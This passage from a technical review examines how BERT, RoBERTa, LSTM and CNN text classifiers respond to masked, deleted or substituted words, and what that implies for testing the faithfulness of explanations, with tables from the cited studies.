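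Shorter texts moved away from the originals after fewer tokens were masked. The SST-2 texts averaged 12 tokens, and masking two moved them well outside the region of the originals on a two-dimensional map. Masking two tokens made little difference to the Wikipedia comments, which averaged 97, but changing the prediction for those comments usually took many more. RoBERTa's vectors for Wikipedia comments also moved less than BERT's, which may help explain why its predictions changed so rarely. These measurements show that masked texts have unusual representations inside the models, but they don't prove that the unfamiliarity caused the predictions to change. Proving that would require a classifier for which masked text is in distribution.

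Crothers and colleagues propose calling fidelity "sensitivity to iterative masking" and make three recommendations:

1. Avoid comparing models with methods that assume they all respond to partly masked text in the same way.
2. Consider whether removing words should change the correct answer on the task in question, because where it shouldn't, resistance to masking may be a strength.
3. Weigh reliance on a few important words against other goals, such as fairness and resistance to deliberate manipulation.

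Their advice still allows the use of masking to compare explanations of the same model.

### Replacing words instead of hiding them

One of their examples is a news item that begins "venezuela prepares for chavez recall vote". BERT correctly classifies it as world news, but masking *vote* or replacing it with *election* changes the prediction to business news. Replacing a word leaves no placeholder in the text, so substitution studies seem to let us count important words without giving the model unfamiliar input. Researchers ran these studies mainly to find weaknesses in classifiers, but they also recorded how many words they had to change.

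Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, replaced important words with near-synonyms until the prediction changed. They tested a CNN (which looks for short word patterns), a bidirectional LSTM and BERT on 1,000 texts from each of five datasets. The CNN and LSTM started from pretrained word vectors. The datasets included MR, which has single-sentence film reviews, and Fake News, which has full articles.

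| Dataset | Average words | Words changed, CNN (%) | Words changed, LSTM (%) | Words changed, BERT (%) | Accuracy before and after, CNN (%) | Accuracy before and after, LSTM (%) | Accuracy before and after, BERT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 20 | 14.3 | 14.9 | 16.7 | 78.0 → 2.8 | 80.7 → 3.1 | 86.0 → 11.5 |
| AG News | 43 | 15.2 | 18.6 | 22.0 | 91.5 → 1.5 | 91.3 → 3.8 | 94.2 → 12.5 |
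| Yelp | 152 | 8.3 | 10.6 | 13.9 | 93.8 → 1.1 | 96.0 → 2.1 | 97.0 → 6.6 |
| IMDB | 215 | 3.5 | 5.1 | 6.1 | 89.2 → 0.0 | 89.8 → 0.3 | 90.9 → 13.6 |
| Fake News | 885 | 11.0 | 10.1 | 11.7 | 96.7 → 15.9 | 94.0 → 16.4 | 97.8 → 19.3 |

BERT needed the most changes on every dataset and kept the most correct answers. This was true even for the short MR sentences, although BERT had been the easier model to disturb when Chen and Ji deleted words from short texts. But BERT needed only 1.1 to 1.3 times as many changes as the LSTM, or about 13 words compared with 11 in an average IMDB review. On IMDB and AG News, the relative gap between the CNN and the LSTM was larger than the gap between the LSTM and BERT. If these counts measured reliance on keywords, the choice between a CNN and an LSTM would matter at least as much as the change to a pretrained transformer.

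Singh, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *Model Robustness with Text Classification*, limited the number of changes instead. They searched for adjective swaps that misled a CNN on Amazon electronics reviews, such as replacing *good* with *fantastic* before a noun. They then applied the same swaps to an LSTM and to DistilBERT, a version of BERT with half as many layers.

| Words changed | CNN accuracy (%) | LSTM accuracy (%) | DistilBERT accuracy (%) |
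|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.1 | 89.1 | 93.0 |
| 1 | 87.4 | 86.1 | 92.0 |
| 2 | 85.9 | 85.2 | 90.4 |
| 3 | 85.7 | 84.9 | 88.4 |

DistilBERT lost 1.0 point after one swap, while the LSTM lost 3.0. After three swaps, DistilBERT had lost 4.6 points, slightly more than either of the other models. Either redundancy or a wider margin could produce this pattern. The swaps came from a search against the CNN, so the test doesn't show how few swaps chosen for DistilBERT would change its predictions.

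Neither study can separate the effects of architecture and pretraining, because all their transformers were pretrained. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Double Perturbation*, trained a small three-layer transformer from scratch and tested it on SST-2 alongside BERT, an LSTM, a CNN and a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order. They used two existing substitution methods: Genetic, which chooses from a list of synonyms, and BAE, which takes replacements from a BERT model. The averages in the last two columns cover only sentences whose prediction changed.

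| Classifier | Accuracy (%) | Predictions changed, Genetic (%) | Predictions changed, BAE (%) | Words replaced, Genetic | Words replaced, BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 81.4 | 57.0 | 69.7 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| CNN | 82.5 | 62.0 | 71.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| LSTM | 81.7 | 60.0 | 68.3 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| Small transformer | 82.1 | 73.0 | 74.3 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| BERT | 92.7 | 41.0 | 61.5 | 3.4 | 1.6 |

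BERT was the hardest to change and the small transformer the easiest. The small transformer and the LSTM had almost the same accuracy, so self-attention by itself evidently didn't protect against changes. This comparison is the most informative of the three for the claim about architecture, but the Genetic results come from only 100 sentences (BAE's come from 872), and the LSTM had pretrained word vectors. BERT differs from the small transformer in size and accuracy as well as pretraining, so its advantage could come from any of these.

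Zhang and colleagues then relaxed the requirement to preserve meaning. They replaced up to two words in each sentence with other plausible words, looking for a nearby sentence on which one further synonym swap would change the prediction. They found one for 95.8% of sentences with the LSTM, after replacing 1.1 words on average, and for 94.3% with BERT, after replacing 1.3. BERT's advantage nearly disappeared when the replacements only had to fit the sentence.

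### Whether the replacements keep the meaning

Replacing a word may both remove a cue and add evidence for the other class. In the additive model, masking a word of weight 1 lowers the total by 1, but replacing it with a word of weight −1 lowers the total by 2. The number of replacements needed to change a prediction therefore depends on how strongly the new words favour the other class, and it can be used to count keywords only if the new words are neutral.

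Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, found that the word substitutions used in these attacks usually do not preserve meaning. They examined four substitution methods, including BAE and the one by Jin and colleagues, on BERT classifiers for AG News and Yelp. For each method, they showed crowdworkers 100 substitutions in context and asked whether each one preserved the meaning. Jin and colleagues' method did best, but only 24% of its substitutions received an average rating above "somewhat agree".

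Most altered texts contain several substitutions, and Hauser and colleagues count a text as valid only if every substitution preserves the meaning. If each has a 24% chance of doing so, a text with two substitutions has about a 6% chance of being valid, and a text with three has just over 1%. Using the actual numbers of substitutions, they estimate that between 96% and 99% of the successfully altered texts did not preserve the meaning. This estimate wrongly assumes that the substitutions in a text are independent. A change of meaning also doesn't always change the correct class, since an article about an election is still news even if a substitute word is wrong.

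Jin and colleagues' method also tended to replace common words with rare ones. On AG News, the original words occurred a median of 736 times in the training data, and the replacements 18 times. About 67% of the original words had their highest relative frequency in the correct class, compared with only 25% of the replacements. So the method often removed a cue and added an opposing one, or added a word that was rare in BERT's fine-tuning data. Replacing words can therefore give a model unfamiliar input, as inserting a placeholder can. When Hauser and colleagues included random near-synonyms in the training texts, the share of predictions that the method could change fell from 85.0% to 52.4% on AG News and from 90.5% to 29.8% on Yelp.

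### How few words can sustain a prediction

To test which words suffice for a prediction, researchers can remove the least important words first. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) called this input reduction in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*. They repeatedly deleted a word with one of the lowest importance scores for as long as the prediction stayed the same, and tried several deletion orders to find the shortest remaining input. Their models all used LSTMs and answered questions about a paragraph (SQuAD), judged whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) or answered questions about an image (VQA).

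On average, the shortened questions or sentences contained 2.3 words for SQuAD, 1.5 for SNLI and 2.3 for VQA. In one case, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was cut to "did", and the model gave the same correct answer while its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. The model still received the full paragraph, first sentence or image along with the shortened text. But Feng and colleagues report similar results on sentiment analysis, where the text is the only input.

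This does not show that *did* was the model's keyword. People scored 80.6 on the full SQuAD questions but only 31.7 on the shortened versions, which they found about as reasonable as questions shortened at random. Feng and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, since the models had never learned to be uncertain about meaningless input. They then fine-tuned the models to be uncertain on shortened texts. Accuracy on normal inputs hardly changed, but the average number of words that sufficed for a SQuAD question rose from 2.3 to 5.0 because the model had learned to treat fragments differently.

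Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020) later found the same behaviour in other architectures. In *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, they observed that short, meaningless fragments preserve question answering models' predictions regardless of the random seed, architecture, pretraining or type of training text.

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, developed a more systematic test. They look for sufficient input subsets, which are minimal sets of words that keep the model's output above a chosen threshold when all other words are masked. They first mask words one at a time, each time recalculating the effects and choosing the word whose masking lowers the output least, until every word is masked. They then restore words in reverse order until the output reaches the threshold, and the restored words form a subset. To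 find more subsets, they mask that one and repeat the process on the remaining words, stopping when those words no longer bring the output to the threshold.

This procedure measures redundancy more directly than a flip fraction does. For the classifier that looks for *great* or *liked*, it finds two subsets of one word each. The result still depends on the margin. The additive classifier with six equal words has six subsets of one word when its bias is −0.5, but only one subset, of four words, when its bias is −3.5.

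Carter and colleagues applied the method to an LSTM that predicted how highly beer reviewers rated the aroma. The median subset contained 3.9% of the review, and most reviews had only one or two subsets. When the researchers ranked the words with integrated gradients or LIME instead, the median rose to 7.7% and 7.2%, respectively. A poorly suited ranking can therefore make nearly twice as many words seem necessary. Carter and colleagues used the average of all word vectors as the placeholder because a vector of zeros, a padding token or deletion changed the predictions more.

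They also trained a CNN that was about as accurate as the LSTM. Its subsets were often single words or short phrases of general praise, such as *delicious*, while the LSTM's tended to combine words, such as *complex* and *aroma*. A subset that was enough for one model to give a high rating was usually not enough for the other. Feng and colleagues had found more agreement between models. When they gave 150 shortened SNLI sentences to a second model that used attention without recurrence, it made the same prediction as the first 81.3% of the time. But the tests differ in difficulty, because the second SNLI model still received the full first sentence and chose among three classes, whereas the beer models had to give a high rating from a few words alone.

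## Whether masked-language-model pretraining makes a classifier robust to masking

Yang and colleagues thought BERT withstood masking better than the LSTM partly because its pretraining had already involved hidden words. Pretraining could help in two ways. First, the mask token is a normal input for BERT, so inserting it may do little harm beyond removing a word. Second, BERT was trained to predict hidden words from their neighbours, so a classifier built on it may still respond to a hidden word's likely meaning. If *great* is hidden in the short film review, for example, *liked* in the next sentence makes a positive word the better guess.

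Either explanation could be true without BERT relying on more keywords. If familiarity is the reason, the test penalises the LSTM for an unfamiliar placeholder. If BERT is reconstructing the hidden word, it could keep its answer even when it normally depends on *great* alone, because *liked* suggests that the word was positive.

### What pretraining covers

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, give the training objective in its standard form. Let M be the set of hidden positions, xᵢ the original token at position i, and x_M the text with placeholders at the positions in M. Training adjusts the model's parameters to minimise

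−Σ log p(xᵢ | x_M), summed over the positions i in M.

The pretraining loss is summed over only the hidden positions. If the model gives the original word a probability of 0.3, that position adds 1.2 to the total, while a probability of 0.03 adds 3.5. This objective trains the model to predict hidden words and uses no class labels.

BERT must predict 15% of its input tokens in pretraining. Of these, 80% become the mask token, 10% become a random word and 10% stay unchanged, so only about 12% of the tokens BERT receives are mask tokens. Devlin and colleagues included the random and unchanged words to reduce the mismatch with fine-tuning, where the mask token does not appear.

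Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, point out that tests of explanations mask anywhere from 0% to 100% of a text, a much wider range than BERT's pretraining covers. Masking 15 words of an average IMDB review is well within the pretraining range, but masking five words of an average TREC question hides half of the text and falls outside it. We therefore expect familiarity with masking to help more on long texts. BERT's advantage in the earlier comparisons did appear mainly on long reviews, but several of those studies deleted words without inserting a placeholder, so familiarity with the mask token can't be the whole explanation.

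Pretraining also hides words at random, whereas a top-k test hides the most informative ones. Randomly masking two of the ten tokens in the short review has a 1 in 45 chance of hiding both *great* and *liked*, while a top-2 test with a good ranking always hides both. During pretraining, BERT therefore sees far fewer texts that have lost all their strongest cues than texts that have lost a few ordinary words.

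The 15% masking rate is a convention, and newer models can be trained with other rates. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tried rates from 20% to 50% and found no single best one, so they used 40% for most of their experiments as a compromise.

### How familiar each placeholder is

BERT has a trained vector for the mask token, but may not have one for other placeholders. For example, the unknown-word token almost never appears in English text encoded with BERT's subword vocabulary, and RoBERTa can encode any text without one. Crothers and colleagues used the unknown-word token for both models, so neither model benefited from its pretraining with masks in their tests.

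How an LSTM trained from scratch handles a placeholder depends on how the researchers prepared the data. Many researchers keep only the most common words and replace the rest with an unknown-word token. The LSTM then learns a vector for that token, but the token stands for a rare word, not a missing one. If the training data contain no placeholder, its vector keeps its random starting values. Masking 15 words then feeds that untrained vector 15 times into the hidden state, which is the LSTM's summary of the text.

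Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, illustrate the problem with an extreme case. Suppose someone fine-tunes BERT to label single words as positive or negative. Masking the word leaves only the mask token, so every importance score depends on the classifier's output for that token. The mask token never appeared in the labelled data, so this output depends largely on the random starting weights and the training settings, even though most people would expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its data.

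Hase and colleagues also measured how much the choice of placeholder matters. They trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa classifiers, with different random seeds, on each of two datasets, SST-2 and the sentence-pair dataset SNLI. They then removed the same random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens in five ways:

- replacing each token with the mask token
- blocking attention to the token, so that no other position can draw on it
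- deleting the token and closing the gap
- setting the token's vector to zero
- averaging the prediction over plausible replacement words from a language model

The mask token and blocked attention reduced accuracy the least. The better of the two beat the third-best method by up to 1.6 points for BERT on SNLI and up to 5.5 for RoBERTa. For BERT on SST-2, zero vectors lowered accuracy by up to 10.5 points more than the mask token did. The same classifier can therefore look much less robust with one placeholder than with another, even when the same words are masked.

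This is fairly direct evidence for familiarity but weaker evidence for reconstruction. A mask token marks a gap that BERT has learned to fill, while blocked attention only makes the word unavailable. If reconstruction helped the classifier a lot, we might expect the mask token to do clearly better than blocked attention, but the two methods gave similar results.

Averaging over plausible words was often more than 10 points worse than the best method. Hase and colleagues use accuracy as a sign of how unfamiliar the altered texts are. That reasoning is less convincing here because a plausible replacement for *great* might be *terrible*, which would lower accuracy even if the new text looked normal.

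### Replacing a word with BERT's guesses

The idea of averaging over plausible words comes from input marginalization, an attribution method that Kim and colleagues proposed in 2020. It masks one word and asks BERT for possible replacements. If p(w) is the probability BERT gives to word w, and f(w) is the classifier's output with w in the gap, the expected output is

Σ p(w) f(w), summed over the possible words w.

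The word's importance is the log-odds of the original output minus the log-odds of this expected output. Kim and colleagues reported that this method ranked words better than replacing them with padding or the unknown-word token.

*Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) reproduced that result and found that it depended on how the test removed words. Kim and colleagues had used BERT's guesses both to rank the words and to replace them in the test. Pham and colleagues added a ranking based on plain deletion and ran the test with both BERT replacement and deletion. The figures below are areas under the curve of the classifier's output as the test removes up to 20% of the tokens, so a lower figure means a better ranking.

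| Dataset and test | Ranked with BERT's guesses | Ranked with padding | Ranked with unknown-word token | Ranked with deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, words deleted | 0.473 | 0.437 | 0.446 | 0.424 |
| SST-2, words replaced by BERT | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.505 | 0.507 |
| SNLI, words deleted | 0.391 | 0.280 | 0.374 | 0.251 |
| SNLI, words replaced by BERT | 0.282 | 0.324 | 0.364 | 0.333 |

In each row, the best ranking was made by removing words the same way the test does. Using different placeholders for the ranking and the test can also distort a comparison between an LSTM and BERT, because the mismatch may hurt one model's ranking more than the other's.

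Pham and colleagues found no evidence that input marginalization was better than deletion on tests without this bias, including agreement with words that people had marked as important. One reason is that some words are very easy to guess. In a sentence about hot air balloons, BERT predicts *hot* with near certainty from *air balloons*. Replacing *hot* with BERT's prediction therefore almost always leaves the text unchanged, so *hot* scores near zero however the classifier uses it. The score stayed near zero even when Pham and colleagues randomised the weights of the classifier's final layer.

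BERT recovered the exact missing word about 49% of the time on SST, 60% on SNLI and 65% on MultiRC, a set of reading-comprehension questions with longer texts. Pretraining evidently gives BERT the ability to fill gaps, which supports part of the pretraining hypothesis. But these figures come from the pretrained model with one word missing, and many easily guessed words carry little information about the class. The figures don't show that a fine-tuned classifier uses this ability when its most important words are missing.

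Pham and colleagues also measured how much accuracy BERT classifiers lose when words disappear.

| Change to the text | SST, points lost | SNLI, points lost | MultiRC, points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token deleted | 3.5 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| One token replaced by BERT | 2.2 | 4.9 | 0.2 |
| About half of the tokens deleted | 16.4 | 25.7 | 17.9 |

With one word missing, the classifier loses little accuracy, and filling the gap with a natural replacement makes little difference. Replacement matters more when many words are missing. LIME's copies lose about half of their words, and when Pham and colleagues filled the gaps with BERT's guesses, LIME's rankings improved slightly but consistently on tests that retrain the classifier. The rankings did not agree better with people's choices.

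### Ordinary and masked fine-tuning

Pretraining affects a classifier only if its effects survive fine-tuning. Madsen and colleagues tested this with RoBERTa in two sizes, with 125 million and 355 million parameters, on 16 datasets. The tasks included sentiment, paraphrase, medical diagnosis and question answering. They repeated each experiment with five random seeds and compared three kinds of training:

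- Ordinary fine-tuning uses only complete texts.
- Masking-only training masks every text at a random rate between 0% and 100%.
- Masked fine-tuning leaves half of each batch complete and masks each text in the other half at a random rate between 0% and 100%.

At each stage of masked fine-tuning, the model was also checked on one complete and one masked copy of the validation texts, and the version that did best was kept.

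Masked fine-tuning didn't reduce performance on complete texts, and slightly improved it on some tasks. Masking-only training reduced performance and often failed to converge. Masked fine-tuning took about twice as many passes through the data. It was sometimes unstable with the larger RoBERTa on two synthetic question-answering tasks, where up to three of the five runs failed.

Madsen and colleagues then masked every token. On a task with a single text, this leaves only the text's length as information, so a classifier should do at least as well as one that always guesses the most common class. RoBERTa did worse than that baseline after ordinary fine-tuning but reached it after either kind of training with masks. Its pretraining with masks had therefore not been enough to bring its classifiers up to the baseline on fully masked text.

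The low scores after ordinary fine-tuning may mostly reflect a poor default answer when the text is masked. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, a classifier that always gives the most common answer scores 62%, and one that always gives the other answer scores 38%, though both ignore the text completely. BERT similarly appears to label masked Wikipedia comments toxic by default. The low scores also don't measure how quickly performance falls when only a few words are missing.

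Madsen and colleagues think fine-tuning probably makes the model forget the mask token. Neural networks often lose an earlier skill when later training doesn't exercise it, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. They didn't test this explanation directly, for example by checking whether the fine-tuned models could still predict hidden words, but another of their findings may support it. Training on complete texts alone often worked too, provided they used masked validation texts to choose which stage of training to keep. Perhaps the model handles masks well early in fine-tuning and loses the ability later. But the default answer may also vary between stages, in which case they would just have been choosing a stage with a good default.

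### Testing whether masked text is in distribution

Performance on fully masked text is easy to judge because the baseline is known. For partly masked text there is no such baseline, so Madsen and colleagues used a statistical test called MaSF, which other researchers had developed for images. It checks whether a text produces unusual values inside the model:

1. Run the classifier on validation texts prepared in the same way as its training texts. For each dimension of each layer's vectors, record the largest value across the tokens.
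2. Do the same for a new text and calculate how rarely the validation texts gave such an extreme value. This gives a p-value for each dimension.
3. Combine the p-values within each layer by Simes's method: sort N p-values from smallest to largest, multiply the i-th by N/i, and take the smallest result. For example, 0.01, 0.2 and 0.5 become 0.03, 0.3 and 0.5, so the combined value is 0.03.
4. Combine the layers by Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of their p-values and multiplies the sum by −2. Comparing the result with those for the validation texts gives one p-value for the whole text.
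5. Combine the p-values for all the test texts by Simes's method. A final value below 5% counts as evidence that some of the texts are out-of-distribution.

Madsen and colleagues used various importance measures to choose which words to mask in the test texts, because text missing its most important words might be unusual even for a model trained with random masks. The masked texts consistently passed the check for unusual inputs only after masked fine-tuning.

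BoolQ was a partial exception because some of its masked text passed even after ordinary fine-tuning. Madsen and colleagues suspect that its 7,542 training texts were too few for RoBERTa to forget the mask token completely. That explanation is doubtful because they don't report the same exception for the five smaller datasets, which include a paraphrase dataset with 2,934 training texts and an inference dataset with 200.

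A text can fail the test even if the model classifies it sensibly. For an ordinarily fine-tuned model, the validation texts contain no masks, so masked text is likely to look unusual regardless. After masked fine-tuning, fully masked texts failed on a few datasets although the classifier performed fine on them, probably because very few validation texts were almost completely masked. Passing the test also can't prove that a text is in distribution. The test is most useful alongside the performance results, which is how Madsen and colleagues use it.

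With masks in distribution, Madsen and colleagues could measure how much the ranked words mattered. They divided the area between the performance curves for top-ranked and random masking by the area for an ideal ranking, which would immediately bring performance down to the fully masked level. When they ranked words by gradient size, the result was 40% on SST-2 but 96% on bAbI-2, a synthetic task. They take the high figure to mean that only a few words are critical on bAbI-2. The architecture and pretraining were the same for both tasks, so the difference must come from the task, the fine-tuning or how well the gradients rank the words.

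### How training with masks changes a masking test

Hase and colleagues had used a similar method three years earlier. They added a second copy of every training text with only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens visible, and gave it the same label. Accuracy on complete texts fell by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. BERT's accuracy on SNLI texts with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points.

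The gaps between placeholders also almost disappeared. Zero vectors, which had done badly after ordinary fine-tuning, came within about two points of blocked attention even with 80% of the tokens missing. BERT's pretraining doesn't use zero vectors as placeholders, so a classifier can evidently learn to tolerate a new placeholder from labelled examples alone. An LSTM might be able to do the same.

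Training with masked texts also changed how far removing the most important words could lower the classifier's confidence. For each text, Hase and colleagues tried about 1,000 sets of words in total to find those whose removal lowered confidence most. The table gives the average fall in the probability of the predicted class when they removed 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens. All the classifiers started from BERT.

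| Dataset | Ordinary fine-tuning (points) | Fine-tuning with masked copies (points) |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 88.0 | 86.2 |
| BoolQ | 72.8 | 47.8 |
| Evidence Inference | 56.3 | 38.7 |
| FEVER | 37.7 | 24.1 |
| MultiRC | 40.0 | 27.0 |

On four of the five datasets, the fall was about a third smaller after training with masked copies. By Yang and colleagues' reasoning about BERT and the LSTM, the classifiers trained this way would rely on more keywords. Hase and colleagues' alternative explanation is that unfamiliar inputs can push a classifier's confidence towards 0 or 1, so a search can easily find sets of words whose removal has a large effect. Training with masked texts may also have changed which cues the classifier uses, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

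Xu, Bowen and Taheri (2025), in *Token Masking Improves Transformer-Based Text Classification*, masked tokens during training to improve accuracy on complete text. They hid each token with a probability between 0 and 0.5 and compared multilingual BERT with two small models pretrained on next-word prediction, Qwen2.5-0.5B and TinyLlama-1.1B. The tasks involved text that mixes languages. Hiding 10% of the tokens usually gave the best results, and most gains were small.

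Xu and colleagues' figures allow a rough check on whether models pretrained with masks cope better with heavy masking in training. BERT, which was pretrained this way, did cope better on sentiment in mixed Spanish and English. With half of the tokens hidden in training, its F1 score rose from 0.510 to 0.533, while Qwen's fell from 0.492 to 0.457 and TinyLlama's from 0.520 to 0.431. But when the task was to identify the language of each word in mixed Nepali and English, BERT's score fell from 0.739 to 0.677, and the other two models' scores rose slightly. Xu and colleagues report only scores on complete text, so their results don't show which model's score would fall more if words were missing from the input.

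### Separating architecture from pretraining

To test the hypothesis fairly, an experimenter would train a recurrent network and a transformer in three ways each: on the labelled task alone, after next-word prediction, and after masked-word prediction. The models would have the same size, vocabulary, pretraining text and fine-tuning, and the same words would be masked with the same placeholder. If architecture affects robustness to masking, the two networks should differ even with the same pretraining. Masked-word prediction should make both networks more robust than next-word prediction does if the pretraining task is what matters.

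Next-word prediction is a useful control because a model trained on it learns a great deal about language without seeing a placeholder. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as a special case of masked-word prediction in which everything to the right of a position is hidden. The visible words therefore always run unbroken from the start of the text, so the model gets no practice with gaps in the middle.

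The table shows the closest evidence for each combination. It comes from separate studies that removed or replaced words in different ways.

| Architecture | No pretraining | Next-word prediction | Masked-word prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | LSTM (masking, word replacement) | ELMo (word deletion) | Empty |
| Transformer | Small transformer (word replacement) | GPT-2 (word deletion) | BERT and RoBERTa (masking, deletion, replacement) |

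The first column comes closest to a matched comparison. In *Double Perturbation*, the small transformer was slightly easier to mislead than the LSTM, although the LSTM had pretrained word vectors.

For the second column, *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (Moradi and Samwald, 2021) compared ELMo, which uses LSTMs pretrained on next-word prediction in both directions, with BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. XLNet is a transformer that learns to predict words in shuffled order, and it was the same size as the BERT model tested. The table gives percentage scores on complete texts and on texts with one random word deleted.

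| Model | TREC, complete | TREC, one word deleted | Points lost | Film reviews, complete | Film reviews, one word deleted | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 84.8 | 72.9 | 11.9 | 87.6 | 72.0 | 15.6 |
| BERT | 90.4 | 75.1 | 15.3 | 92.2 | 73.7 | 18.5 |
| RoBERTa | 93.1 | 76.2 | 16.9 | 94.0 | 74.5 | 19.5 |
| XLNet | 92.0 | 76.2 | 15.8 | 93.1 | 74.7 | 18.4 |

ELMo lost the fewest points, but it had the lowest scores both before and after deletion. BERT and XLNet lost almost the same amount, which gives no sign that masked-word prediction protects against deletion. These losses are surprisingly large compared with the 3.5 points BERT lost on SST when Pham and colleagues deleted one token. The likely reason is how Moradi and Samwald chose and labelled the texts. They checked the altered texts by hand and corrected the label where the deletion had changed the meaning, so a classifier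 that kept its original answer could count as wrong. They also stopped at 200 altered texts per dataset, while the scores for complete texts come from the full test sets. With so few texts, a score near 75% is uncertain by about six points either way.

Neerudu, Oota and colleagues (2023), in *On Robustness of Finetuned Transformer-based NLP Models*, compared BERT with GPT-2, a transformer pretrained to predict the next word. When they removed nouns, BERT kept 92% of its original accuracy on SST-2 and GPT-2 kept 93%. On a task of matching questions to sentences that answer them, BERT kept 82% and GPT-2 kept 87%. They conclude that GPT-2 is more robust overall, but a model with low initial accuracy has less to lose on this measure. On RTE, a small inference dataset, GPT-2 kept 101% of its accuracy, but it had started at 57%, not far above chance. The two models also had different pretraining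 data. Still, GPT-2 kept about as much of its accuracy as BERT without seeing masks in pretraining, so masked-word prediction doesn't seem necessary for tolerating missing words. Neither this study nor the one by Moradi and Samwald tests whether familiarity with the mask token helps, because deleting a word leaves no placeholder.

Researchers could now properly fill the two cells for pretrained transformers. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained 38 transformers with up to a billion parameters, using masked-word prediction, next-word prediction or one after the other. Their main comparison used the same architecture and the same texts in the same order. Models trained with masked-word prediction classified complete texts more accurately, while those trained with next-word prediction learned faster at first and were less sensitive to fine-tuning settings. Gisserot-Boukhlef's team released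 the models, so a masking test would need only fine-tuning. The models pretrained with 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of tokens hidden would be especially useful, because if this pretraining makes classifiers tolerate masks, those pretrained at higher rates should tolerate more of them.

*Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) provides a second set of matched transformers, called Ettin, with 17 million to a billion parameters. Half are encoders, which use context from both sides as BERT does, and half are decoders, which predict the next word. The encoders did better at classification, but they were tested on complete text, so the result doesn't establish how either kind responds to masked text.

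The most important missing comparison is a recurrent classifier pretrained on masked words. None of these studies tests one, so they can't show whether such pretraining would give an LSTM the robustness attributed to BERT. The training objective doesn't require attention, so a recurrent network that processes the text in both directions could also learn to predict masked words. Newer recurrent designs such as Mamba and xLSTM would be natural candidates. It is unclear whether anyone has run a masking test on recurrent classifiers pretrained this way.

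## Classifiers trained on text with words removed

Another way to deal with unfamiliar masked text is to mask words in both the training and test texts and train a new classifier for each amount of masking. Masked fine-tuning instead prepares one classifier to handle all amounts.

However, accuracy after retraining shows how much usable information about the class remains in the text, not which words the original classifier used. Suppose a classifier relies only on *great*. Masking *great* in the short film review removes its only cue, but a new classifier trained on reviews with *great* masked can learn to use *liked* and still predict "positive". The retrained classifier can therefore be highly accurate even if the original relied on one keyword.

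### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced this approach for images under the name ROAR (remove and retrain). It has four steps:

1. Train a classifier and rank the pixels of every training and test image with an attribution method.
2. Replace the top-ranked share of each image, such as 10%, with an uninformative average value.
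3. Train a new classifier from random weights on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat with larger shares, and compare the results with those for randomly chosen pixels.

The random baseline shows how much retraining matters. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs, the original classifier was 76.68% accurate. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels reduced its accuracy to 0.5%, but classifiers retrained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore came from unfamiliar input rather than lost information. Images may tolerate more removal than text because neighbouring pixels are often alike.

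ROAR can give misleading results on redundant text because it ranks the features only once. If the original classifier relies on *great* alone, a faithful ranking puts *great* first but won't necessarily put *liked* second. ROAR might then mask *great* and *movie*, and the new classifier could still use *liked*, so accuracy would stay high even though the ranking was right. Accuracy clearly below the random baseline is evidence that a ranking is good, but accuracy near the baseline could mean either a poor ranking or a redundant text.

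In their 2021 comparison of an LSTM with RoBERTa, Madsen and colleagues used Recursive ROAR, a version of ROAR that ranks the remaining words again with each newly trained classifier. For example, once *great* is masked, the new classifier relies on *liked*, so a faithful ranking method puts *liked* first and the next round masks it. In a test on artificial data with 16 features, four of which carried the same information, Recursive ROAR matched the best possible order of removal, while plain ROAR did worse.

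Retraining after every token would take too long, so each round masks another 10% of the tokens. A round this large can still leave redundant words unmasked. On bAbI-3, a synthetic question-answering task, RoBERTa scored 65% after about 30 tokens were masked in one round. Masking only ten tokens, with a new ranking after each one, lowered the score to 30%.

### An LSTM and RoBERTa after retraining

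Madsen and colleagues used a bidirectional LSTM with an attention layer and the smaller of the two standard RoBERTa models. They trained each model on eight datasets with five random seeds. Diabetes and Anemia consist of hospital records. In the three bAbI tasks, answering a question requires one, two or three sentences of a passage, depending on the task. The percentages below are accuracies for bAbI and F1 scores for the other datasets.

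| Dataset | Average tokens (LSTM) | LSTM, complete text | RoBERTa, complete text | LSTM, all masked | RoBERTa, all masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 20 | 82 | 94 | 33 | 33 |
| IMDB | 181 | 90 | 95 | 33 | 33 |
| Diabetes | 2,207 | 81 | 76 | 45 | 45 |
| Anemia | 2,267 | 88 | 86 | 39 | 41 |
| SNLI | 16 | 78 | 91 | 67 | 71 |
| bAbI-1 | 38 | 100 | 100 | 15 | 15 |
| bAbI-2 | 96 | 68 | 100 | 16 | 17 |
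| bAbI-3 | 308 | 60 | 81 | 20 | 18 |

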